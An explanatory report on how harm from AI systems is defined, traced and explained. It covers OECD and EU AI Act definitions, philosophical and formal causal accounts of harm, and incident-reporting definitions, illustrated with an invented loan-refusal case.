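# How harm from AI systems is defined, traced and explained

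## AI systems, the people around them and what an explanation is

An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and other systems steer cars or write text. A person can end up worse off because of how somebody designed, built or used one. It is often hard to find out whether this happened and who should answer for it, partly because many AI systems contain no readable statement of why they gave one output rather than another. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have each worked on part of the problem, and they sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

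The definition above is a shorter version of the one in *What is AI?*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states. Its member countries revised the full definition in 2023. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses nearly the same wording, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The OECD meant its definition to be broad, covering systems that reason from rules people wrote as well as systems trained on data, and deliberately left liability aside.

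### Ana's loan

In an invented case, Ana applies to a bank for a loan to buy a flat. The bank assesses applicants with a scoring model, a program that estimates how likely each of them is to repay. The bank bought the model from a vendor and adjusted it on records of its own past loans. Ana's result is a refusal, which a clerk at the bank confirms, and she loses the flat.

### Written rules and learned models

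The bank's staff could have written the rules themselves, such as refusing a loan if the monthly repayment would exceed 40 per cent of monthly income. Such a rule does not include the reason for it. The OECD gives the example of a driving program with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop", where the code does not mention the purpose (avoiding accidents, obeying the law). But because a person wrote the bank's rule, anyone who doubts the 40 per cent limit can ask that person why they chose it.

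A learned model comes about differently. A developer picks a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and a procedure called training sets the numbers. A very simple credit model looks like this:

z = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years in current job

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the parameters. Training starts with arbitrary parameter values. The procedure computes p for thousands of past loans, measures how far the estimates are from what the borrowers did, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The weight given to debt, w₂, has its value because that value fitted the old loans best, not because anyone at the bank or the vendor decided how much debt should count.

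A person can still understand a model this small. If w₂ is 0.5 for every €10,000 of debt, each further €10,000 multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65, and a loan officer can judge whether that seems sensible. A neural network stacks many such formulas in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next, and may have many billions of parameters. A single one of these parameters seldom corresponds to anything a loan officer would recognise. An engineer can print out every parameter, but no line of the printout gives the reason for a refusal.

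A model learned from data can still be readable. Decision-tree learning, which the OECD also mentions, produces a tree of logical conditions, and a short tree reads much like rules a person might have written.

### The model and the system around it

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research literature and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that many of them do not clearly distinguish a model from a system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters together with their architecture, which specifies how the parameters turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Whether an unclear item belongs to the model depends on whether it is a component made of trained parameters. In a chatbot, further training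 that alters the parameters (fine-tuning) changes the model, while the operator's standing instructions and a database that the chatbot draws on are outside it.

Sun and colleagues devised this test for neural networks, but it also applies to credit scoring. Ana's bank changed the model when it adjusted the parameters using its own records. If it had only changed the cut-off, the estimated risk above which it refuses a loan, it would have changed the system but not the model. Two banks with the same model can therefore treat the same applicant differently if their cut-offs differ.

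How far outwards an AI system extends is less settled. Sun and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading of a 2019 OECD framework, a program that produces a credit score is not an AI system by itself, because it lacks an actuator, a part that acts on the world. Instead, the bank staff act by approving or refusing the loan. Elsewhere, the same framework allows a human to be the actuator. This wider reading suits questions of harm better, since what happens to an applicant can depend on the clerk's instructions as well as the score. From here on, "AI system" means a model together with the data sources, software, settings and procedures through which people use it, including the bank's procedure for confirming refusals.

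The distinction between a model and the system built around it can matter in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because components outside the model had drawn out the behaviour.

### Design, development and use

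The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the life of an AI system into seven phases, from planning to retirement, that often repeat and need not come in order. A coarser division into design, development and use is enough for tracing a harm to its origin.

In design, people decide what the system is for, what it should predict and from which inputs. The specification its developers work to can fail to capture what people want from the system, a gap that Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls "under-specificity". For example, a lender wants borrowers who can afford their loans, but the vendor needs a quantity it can count in old records. It might settle on "missed three payments within two years", which is not quite the same as being unable to afford the loan.

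Development turns the design into a working model. Developers collect data, train the model and test it. The AI Act distinguishes three kinds of data by their use: training data are used to fit the parameters, validation data to tune the settings that training does not change, and testing data to check the system independently before it goes on the market. Developers also decide which years of lending the records should cover and what to do about applicants whom earlier lenders turned away, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. They decide how much error is tolerable and whether it matters if the errors fall mostly on one group.

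Use begins when the system goes into operation. Ana's bank has to set the cut-off, decide what the clerk sees on the screen and whether the clerk may overrule the result, and check now and then whether the estimates match later repayments. Habli counts the whole technical, physical and social setting as part of use, including an organisation's tendency to rely on the technology when short of staff. He also separates direct effects, as when software controls a driverless car, from effects that pass through a human decision, such as Ana's refusal, which went through a clerk, or a treatment that a doctor chooses after reading a system's advice.

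These phases overlap in practice. A bank that retrains a model it has bought is doing development work on a product already in use. Some systems also keep adapting after deployment, and the OECD warns in *What is AI?* that such changes can invalidate earlier assurances about performance and safety.

### The parties

Under the AI Act, a provider is a firm or other body that develops or commissions an AI system and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. So the vendor is a provider and the bank is a deployer. "User" will mean the individual who works with the system's output, in this case the clerk.

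Ana is an affected person because the output changes her situation even though she never uses the system. The Act's 68 definitions, as adopted in 2024, do not include "affected person", though the phrase appears in the definition of AI literacy.

Firms do not always fit one role. The OECD (2026), in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, sorts companies into three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data and computing power, companies that design, build, deploy and operate AI systems, and companies that use them. It lists financial institutions among the users, but accepts that a company which modifies an existing model and redeploys it for its own purposes could belong in the second group. Ana's bank did something close to that. Similarly, under EU law, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, though Sun and colleagues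 find it unclear how much modification that takes.

The parties also differ in what they can find out. According to Habli, deployers of general-purpose AI often lack access to the model and the data behind it. A loan applicant will usually have even less access. The glossary to the OECD's guidance uses a broader term, "stakeholders", for everyone whom AI systems involve or affect, "directly or indirectly". This would include anyone who had planned to live in the flat with Ana.

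### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency is information about who built a system, what data they used, what purpose they built it for and how well it did in tests. A model is interpretable if people can follow directly how it gets from input to output, as they can with the four-parameter formula. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for an output. Sometimes reading an interpretable model is enough. Otherwise, someone has to apply a separate method, called a post-hoc method, to a model that people cannot read. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but observe that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of language models and many other modern models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

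A system can have one of these qualities and lack another. If a vendor sells a formula short enough to fit on an index card but keeps it secret, the model is interpretable, but Ana learns nothing. The bank might also publish pages about its training data and test results and still be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", even though it could find out the reasons.

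Other writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors separate the two while others treat them as interchangeable. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with people from industry and academia; in 10 of 15 interviews, interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) ties interpretability to "how" a model made a decision and explainability to "why". Writers agree more on transparency, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats as a property of a system and its governance, close to the sense above.

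The term most likely to confuse newcomers is "mechanistic interpretability", a research field that analyses the internal computations of networks nobody can follow directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues class it as post-hoc. Official bodies have noticed the general confusion over terms. In February 2026 the US Treasury released a lexicon of AI terms for financial firms, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026). The rest of this report uses the three words as defined at the start of this discussion.

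The meaning of "explanation" is also unsettled. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined any explainability objective. These figures are rough, since the researchers agreed with 88 per cent of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Errors at that rate could change the 11 per cent figure considerably in either direction, but could hardly account for the difference between the two figures.

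Here, an explanation is an account of what caused a system to produce a particular output. If Ana asks why the bank refused her, one possible explanation is that her debts pushed the estimate past the cut-off. Müller argues that people who ask this kind of question also want a justification, because they worry that the decision rests on the wrong criteria, such as a bias against foreigners. A causal account can be correct without justifying the decision. If the model had marked Ana down for her postcode, telling her so would explain the refusal but also give her a ground for objecting to it. Whether the cause was also a good reason is a separate question, which nobody can settle by inspecting the model alone.

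Müller thinks people currently need the humans who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. He does not expect the software to justify itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation has value only if its audience can understand it and act on it. An engineer at the vendor who is looking for a fault needs a different explanation from the one that would help Ana decide whether to apply elsewhere.

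### What the case leaves open

Did the refusal harm Ana? She lost the flat, but judging harm requires comparing her situation with an alternative, and a human loan officer might also have refused her. If something did harm her, was it the vendor's model, the bank's adjustment of it, the cut-off or the clerk's confirmation? Who made the choice behind it, and in which phase? How could Ana show any of this when the vendor and the bank hold the model, the records and the settings? Does either owe her an explanation, even if the refusal was sound?

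## What it means for someone to be harmed

Losing the flat was bad for Ana, but whether the refusal harmed her depends on what else harm requires. On one view, the refusal must also have wronged her. On another, it only needs to have left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On a third, it only needs to have put her in a bad state.

### Setbacks and wrongs

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, based his account of harm on interests. A person has an interest in something when she has a stake in how it turns out, as Ana does in where she will live. Nature and bad luck can defeat an interest, but Feinberg held that only human beings can "invade" one, and that only an invasion harms the interest's owner in the usual legal sense. He allowed that an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense. For the criminal law he narrowed the idea further, arguing that the state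 should prohibit only those setbacks to interests that are also wrongs, meaning that they violate somebody's rights. By that standard, the bank harmed Ana only if the refusal violated one of her rights, perhaps a right not to be denied a loan because of her ethnic origin. A sound refusal could set back her interests just as much without counting as a harm.

This suits a legislator deciding what to punish better than it suits an investigator. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, agrees with the philosopher Ben Bradley that the definition of harm should not include wrongness, because a boulder that falls on someone harms her in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it, and justified force in self-defence still harms the attacker. If harm and wrong are separate, an investigator can find out whether Ana ended up worse off before deciding whether anyone treated her badly.

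### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely discussed account of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In Hanna's formulation, an event e is overall harmful for a person S if and only if S is better off in the closest possible world where e does not occur than S is as a result of e. The closest possible world is the one most similar to the actual world. In Ana's case, we imagine that the refusal didn't happen, change as little else as possible, and ask whether she would have been better off.

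In Bradley's objection from omission, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts this awkward result. The Joker harms Robin by stopping the gift, and he does so only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must also harm Robin, if only slightly. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can add a threshold so that trivial losses do not count as harm. The objection matters for lending because a bank that refuses a loan seems to be withholding a benefit.

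Preemption causes a different problem. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* discusses a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed it in both. Batman is better off than he would have been, so the comparative account implies that the Joker did not harm him. Hanna responds by distinguishing overall harm from harm in some respect, but de Villiers Botha concludes that the account still faces both problems.

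Causal accounts say that an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state, without comparing her situation to a world in which the event never happened. These accounts depend on what "bad" means, and Johansson and Risberg test the available readings. If the state must be bad in itself, killing someone painlessly is normally harmless, because being dead is not bad in itself. If the person must be worse off than before, a mother who drugs her sick child to stop his recovery does him no harm, because he is no sicker than he was. The refusal would not have harmed Ana either, because she did not own the flat the day before. On another reading, a state is bad if the person would have been better off not being in it. But then Batman harms Robin by giving him very good clubs if he would otherwise have given him even better ones.

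Johansson and Risberg propose that an event harms a person if and only if it adversely affects her well-being. This account fits all their cases, but they concede that it may be less illuminating than its rivals. That limits its practical use, because it doesn't help an auditor who cannot tell whether a refusal adversely affected Ana.

### Bradley's proposal to give up the notion

After reviewing this record in 2012, Bradley recommended that serious ethical theory abandon the concept of harm and use less problematic concepts instead. He called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" that deserved to "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Philosophers are still responding to him, as in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025).

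Legislators have not followed his advice. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the EU's draft AI Act. They add that people get by with an informal understanding of harm, but an autonomous system has none, so it needs a written definition to guide its actions. They attribute the confusion about harm to philosophers using the word "cause" without defining it. Computer scientists and philosophers who study causation had encountered preemption long before and had built formal tools to handle it.

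Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, likewise noticed that the puzzle cases about harm were the same as those about causation. Both teams reply to Bradley by writing out a causal model, so that anyone who disputes the verdict has to say which variable, equation or value is wrong. This handles preemption well, but it moves the problem of omission into the choice of a default, the baseline for judging harm, and people can still disagree about that choice.

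### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a number. "If the act had not occurred" leaves open what would have taken its place, so they require whoever asks about harm to name a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard guidelines. (The word has nothing to do here with borrowers who fail to repay.) Suppose someone takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows. Let ā be the default action, Y(ā) the outcome it would have led to, and U how good things are for the affected person. For outcomes that one can list, the harm is

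h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action could have led to. P is the chance of y′ under the default, given what in fact happened. The max term discards the cases in which the person would have been no better off, and in the others it measures how much she lost. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives expected harm and expected benefit, which one can work out before acting.

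Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent recover.

To work out the harm, Richens and colleagues suppose that three independent traits settle what happens to each patient. Half of all patients are robust and would survive without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to Treatment 2. A patient on Treatment 1 lives if she is robust or not resistant. A patient on Treatment 2 lives if she is not allergic. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies under the treatment and would have lived without it:

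- Treatment 1: harm is 0, because robust patients always survive it. Benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 (not robust, not resistant).
- Treatment 2: harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 (robust but allergic). Benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 (not robust, not allergic).

Out of 100 patients, this comes to:

| | Live either way | Live only if treated | Die only if treated | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
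| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both treatments. An algorithm that maximises survival therefore ranks the two treatments equally, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

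A clinical trial, however large, could not distinguish between the treatments either. It would show 50 per cent survival without treatment and 80 per cent with each drug. But no patient is both treated and untreated, so nobody can observe whether a woman who died on Treatment 2 would have lived without it. The survival figures alone are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. The value of 0.1 for Treatment 2 assumes that the allergy is unrelated to robustness. If every allergic patient were frail, Treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if every one were robust, it would harm 20 in 100 patients.

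*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) identifies the same obstacle: a doctor may reasonably think it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one, but no one can ever observe the groups in the table. Averages can also hide harm. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes ten people for whom a treatment looks worth recommending because its average effect is positive, although it would harm five of them.

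Some statisticians avoid the counterfactual definition for this reason. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that narrowing the range usually requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. They prefer to call a treatment harmful when its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care, which a trial can establish once people agree on the utilities. By their measure, Treatments 1 and 2 are equally good. The choice between the definitions therefore depends partly on whether it matters that ten of the people who die under Treatment 2 would have survived without treatment, as it very likely does to the doctor and the relatives.

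To account for harm in decisions, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ expresses how averse one is to causing harm. Treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero. They tested this method on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

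Aversion to harm leads to different choices from ordinary caution. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never chooses that trade. If the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment, because its objective does not separate losses that it causes from losses that the market would have caused anyway. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade. More generally, Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will lead to needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions affect outcomes, even if engineers retrain the system afterwards.

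### Actual causes and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a more elaborate idea of causation and a different kind of default. Their causal models consist of variables, equations that state how each variable depends on others, and a setting that fixes the background facts. Let X = x be the event in question, x′ an alternative to it, o the actual outcome and o′ a different one. Then X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

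- AC1. X = x and O = o both happened.
- AC2. For some set of other variables W, with actual values w, changing X to x′ while holding W at w gives o′. In symbols: [X ← x′, W ← w] O = o′.
- AC3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would do.

When W is empty, AC2 is the "but for" test, which is met if the outcome would have been different without x. Holding some facts fixed lets the definition handle cases where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome without x.

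To get from causation to harm, they add a utility u(o) for each outcome and a default utility d, a level below which an outcome counts as bad. The event X = x harms a person if

- H1. u(o) < d, and
- H2. there are an x′ and an o′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

For strict harm a further condition must hold for that same x′:

- H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would in fact have led to, with nothing held fixed.

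The paper's main test case is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him far more severely. Let F = 1 mean steering into the fence and F = 0 mean doing nothing. The outcome O, which is also Bob's utility, is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. Take d = 1. H1 holds because 0.5 < 1. To test H2, hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car, and change F to 0. The car then hits nothing and O = 1, so H2 also holds. Steering into the fence therefore harmed Bob.

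However, H3 fails because, with nothing held fixed, F = 0 leads to the collision, and 0.5 is not less than or equal to 0. The manufacturer can therefore admit harm, deny strict harm and argue that its policy was justified. Bob answers that the model is missing an option, F = 2, in which the car alerts him and he swerves round the obstacle. If he is right about his driving, F = 2 leads to O = 1 and the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle this dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether the model should include F = 2 and whether Bob could have avoided the obstacle.

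The bombed refugee camp is a case of preemption. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels. It bombs the camp, which turns out to be full of refugees whom the rebels were about to attack and kill. The simple comparison implies that the bombing harmed nobody, since the refugees would have died anyway. In the model, B stands for the bombing and K for the rebels killing the refugees, so K = 1 only if the rebels attack while the refugees are still alive. In fact B = 1 and K = 0. If K is held at 0 and B is changed to 0, the refugees live. If the default is that they are alive, H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because the refugees' actual outcome, death, is no better than what would have happened without the bombing. The harm is therefore strict.

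In the missed-tumour case, a system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but it overlooks one patient's operable tumour and he dies. The hospital and the family can agree about the causes, and the hospital may even accept that a human would probably have caught the tumour. It argues that using the system is the best policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. The family compares it with the operation he should have had. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about d. If d is the utility of surviving after surgery, H1 holds and the missed diagnosis harmed him. If d is as low as the utility of the outcome he actually got, H1 fails and there was no harm. But with d set that low, H1 would also fail for anything else that led to his death in the same setting, including a gross blunder by a nurse.

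### Where the two definitions differ

The definitions give different numbers for the two treatments. The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), measures harm as the shortfall from the default, d, or from the better alternative outcome, whichever is lower. With a cure as the default, Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent are patients who die on Treatment 1 (20 per cent of the total) but would have survived on Treatment 2 (80 per cent of those). Richens and colleagues, whose figures were 0 and 10 per cent, object that this confuses a less effective drug with a harmful one, since Treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

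Beckers and colleagues reply that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which they consider absurd. Richens and colleagues can answer that the default depends on the question. For a doctor who neglects a duty to give Treatment 1, the default is Treatment 1, and on the figures above withholding it has an expected harm of 0.3. They can give a similar answer when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug. If the default is what the guidelines require, the formula gives zero harm, which Beckers and colleagues think is plainly wrong. But Richens and colleagues can instead compare the drug with no treatment, which gives a harm above zero.

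The definitions also handle reserve causes differently. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues uses the "but for" test, so under it there is no harm in the refugee camp example. For such cases they offer a variant that counts only the effects of an action along chosen causal paths. In this example, it leaves out the action's effect on the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to choose the paths, so a modeller can choose them to get a preferred result.

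Their own definition has similar leeway, and it can imply harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot if the soldier's officer attempts a rescue, the other if he does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives. So by AC2 the officer's inaction caused the death, and given any default better than death, it harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded. The same step gives the right verdict on the drone but the wrong one here.

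### Ana's refusal under both definitions

Suppose, on an invented scale, that a refusal is worth 0 to Ana, a loan that she repays is worth 1, and a loan that she cannot repay is worth −1, since she would then lose the flat and her savings as well. Suppose also that she would have repaid with probability 0.8. A bank with a cut-off at 15 per cent risk would still turn her down. The formula of Richens and colleagues then gives:

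| Default action | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The bank grants the loan | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A human underwriter decides, and grants it with probability 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| A fair model decides, and also refuses | 0 | 0 |
| A fair model decides, and grants the loan | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The benefit is the chance that the refusal spared her a loan she could not have repaid. In the underwriter's row, I assume the underwriter is no better than the model at predicting who will repay. A fair model is, for instance, one that ignores her postcode. It would still refuse her if her debts alone put her over the cut-off.

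The definition of Beckers and colleagues compares Ana's outcome with d. Suppose she would in fact have repaid. H2 holds, because refusing the loan rather than granting it left her with 0 instead of 1, so whether the refusal harmed her depends on H1. If applicants who can repay may expect a loan, d = 1 and the refusal harmed her. If nobody owes her a loan, as with the golf clubs, d = 0 and it did not. One can also set d to what a human underwriter or a fair model would have given her, which is 1 if they would have granted the loan and 0 if they would have refused it.

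The two definitions give different results if an underwriter reviews every application that the model accepts and would have refused Ana's. With "the model accepts her" as the default action, the basic formula gives zero harm, because she would have lost the loan anyway. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the underwriter never refused her, in which case the model's refusal caused her loss and, with d = 1, harmed her. Under the basic formula, a bank with two faulty checks could excuse each one by arguing that the other would also have led to a refusal.

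### Should the default vary with context?

Both teams let the default vary, and the golf club example shows why. If Robin had paid for the clubs and Batman were the shop assistant, Batman would clearly harm Robin by keeping them, yet the causal structure would be the same. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with tipping, where no single default gives the right answer in every country. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could reasonably expect in the United States, but not in a country without the custom.

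*Quantifying Harm* lets the baseline for measuring harm, d, depend on what a person is used to. Suppose a patient can take medication that keeps her stable, worth 0.5, or have surgery that cures her, worth 1, but has a small probability p of killing her, worth 0. If d is full health, the medication does harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful. If she has lived with the medication for years and d is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5p. Medication is then less harmful, which reflects a sensible reluctance to gamble when one already has something good enough.

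The same reasoning is harder to accept in lending. If banks have refused people in Ana's neighbourhood for decades, her neighbours may have come to expect refusals. If the default for judging harm follows their expectations, the next refusal would count as harmless. People's expectations are sometimes a result of earlier harm, so they cannot be the only guide to setting the default.

Some philosophers object to the variation itself. Alastair Norcross holds that we can say only that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, never simply that it harmed her. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends against him the claim that an act can simply harm someone. Johansson and Risberg consider it an advantage of their own account that it does not make harm depend on context.

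Sawant and Stensrud give a more practical warning, using an invented example about tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with an infection that is less resistant but still worse than a latent one. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that compared each new treatment only with its current one could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, each time on good evidence, and end up with something more harmful than no treatment.

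This circle arises because the comparison changes at every step and counts how many patients lose, but not how much they lose. If the default stays fixed, Richens and colleagues' harm-adjusted utility gives each treatment a single score, and single scores cannot form a circle. The example is therefore a good reason to keep one default throughout a decision, but not to use the same default for every question. Comparing Ana's refusal with a granted loan measures her loss from the decision. Comparing it with an underwriter's likely decision measures her loss from automation, and comparing it with a fair model's decision measures her loss from a defect. A bank could truthfully report that she lost nothing because of the defect, even though she lost the flat because of the decision, so anyone who claims that a system did or did not harm someone needs to state the default.

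## How public bodies define an AI harm

A regulator that wants thousands of firms to report harm needs a definition that a compliance officer can apply within days, preferably one that other countries share. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI "incident" is. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) reports that two public databases of AI incidents both show steep growth but have very different totals, probably because the people who run them define and collect harms differently.

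Hoffmann and Frase wrote a framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET is not a public body, but it developed the framework by labelling about 100 real cases and talking to the OECD and NIST, the US standards agency. The framework is more explicit about causes than the OECD's definitions.

### From hazard to disaster

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which draw on a survey of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four classes of harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act uses a very similar list to define a "serious incident", because the OECD took its wording partly from a draft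 of the Act.

| | OECD: incident | OECD: serious incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health | A death, or serious harm to health | As in the OECD's serious incident |
| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption of its running | Disruption both serious and irreversible | As in the OECD's serious incident |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | The same, if serious | Breach of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights |
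| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | The same, if serious | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The OECD's classes of harm are wider than their names suggest. Health includes mental health. Property includes financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation, but damage to a person's reputation falls under rights. An attack on an election counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as such, and as harm to a community elsewhere. The OECD lets each country decide what counts as serious, and accepts that small incidents can add up to a serious one. It ranks the AI disaster above serious incidents, defining it as one that disrupts a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope".

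The OECD defines an AI hazard using the same list of harms as an AI incident, but a hazard is an event or circumstance that only "could plausibly lead" to one of them. A hazard is serious if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. An incident requires that harm has actually happened, and the OECD classes near misses as hazards.

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. If a bank installs a model that lowers some applicants' scores because of their postcode, the hazard exists from the first day. The risk depends on how many applicants are close enough to the cut-off for the postcode to matter, and on how badly a refusal would affect them. Harm occurs only when the bank refuses someone a loan because of their postcode.

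Unlike the OECD, Wei and Heim define a hazard as a flaw in the system itself and count a near miss as an incident.

The OECD intended its definitions as groundwork for a common reporting framework, which followed in 2025. Perset and Aranda wanted such a framework to record the type of harm and its severity, geographic scale, reversibility and recurrence, among other things. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice on incident reporting names this framework as one the EU seeks to align with. The OECD did not press for a shared threshold. Its blog post *Name it to tame it* explains that the definitions leave each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to deal with.

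### Serious incidents in the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents but not hazards. It leaves much of the definition of a serious incident vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad criticism of this from industry. The European Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* in September 2025 to clarify the definition.

According to the draft, a system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, but the draft describes one as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as a misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy or temporary downtime.

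The Commission's wording fits a sudden failure better than a lasting condition. A system that causes damage year after year by doing exactly what its provider intended has not deviated from anything. The OECD's definition covers that situation because it includes "circumstance" as well as "event" and "use" as well as "malfunction". The Commission also goes beyond its own narrow wording. One of its examples of a reportable breach is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods, and such a system might be working as its designers planned.

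The draft gives four examples of indirect causes:

- A system misreads a medical image, and a physician relies on it and makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
- A recruitment system discards well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed.
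- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan.

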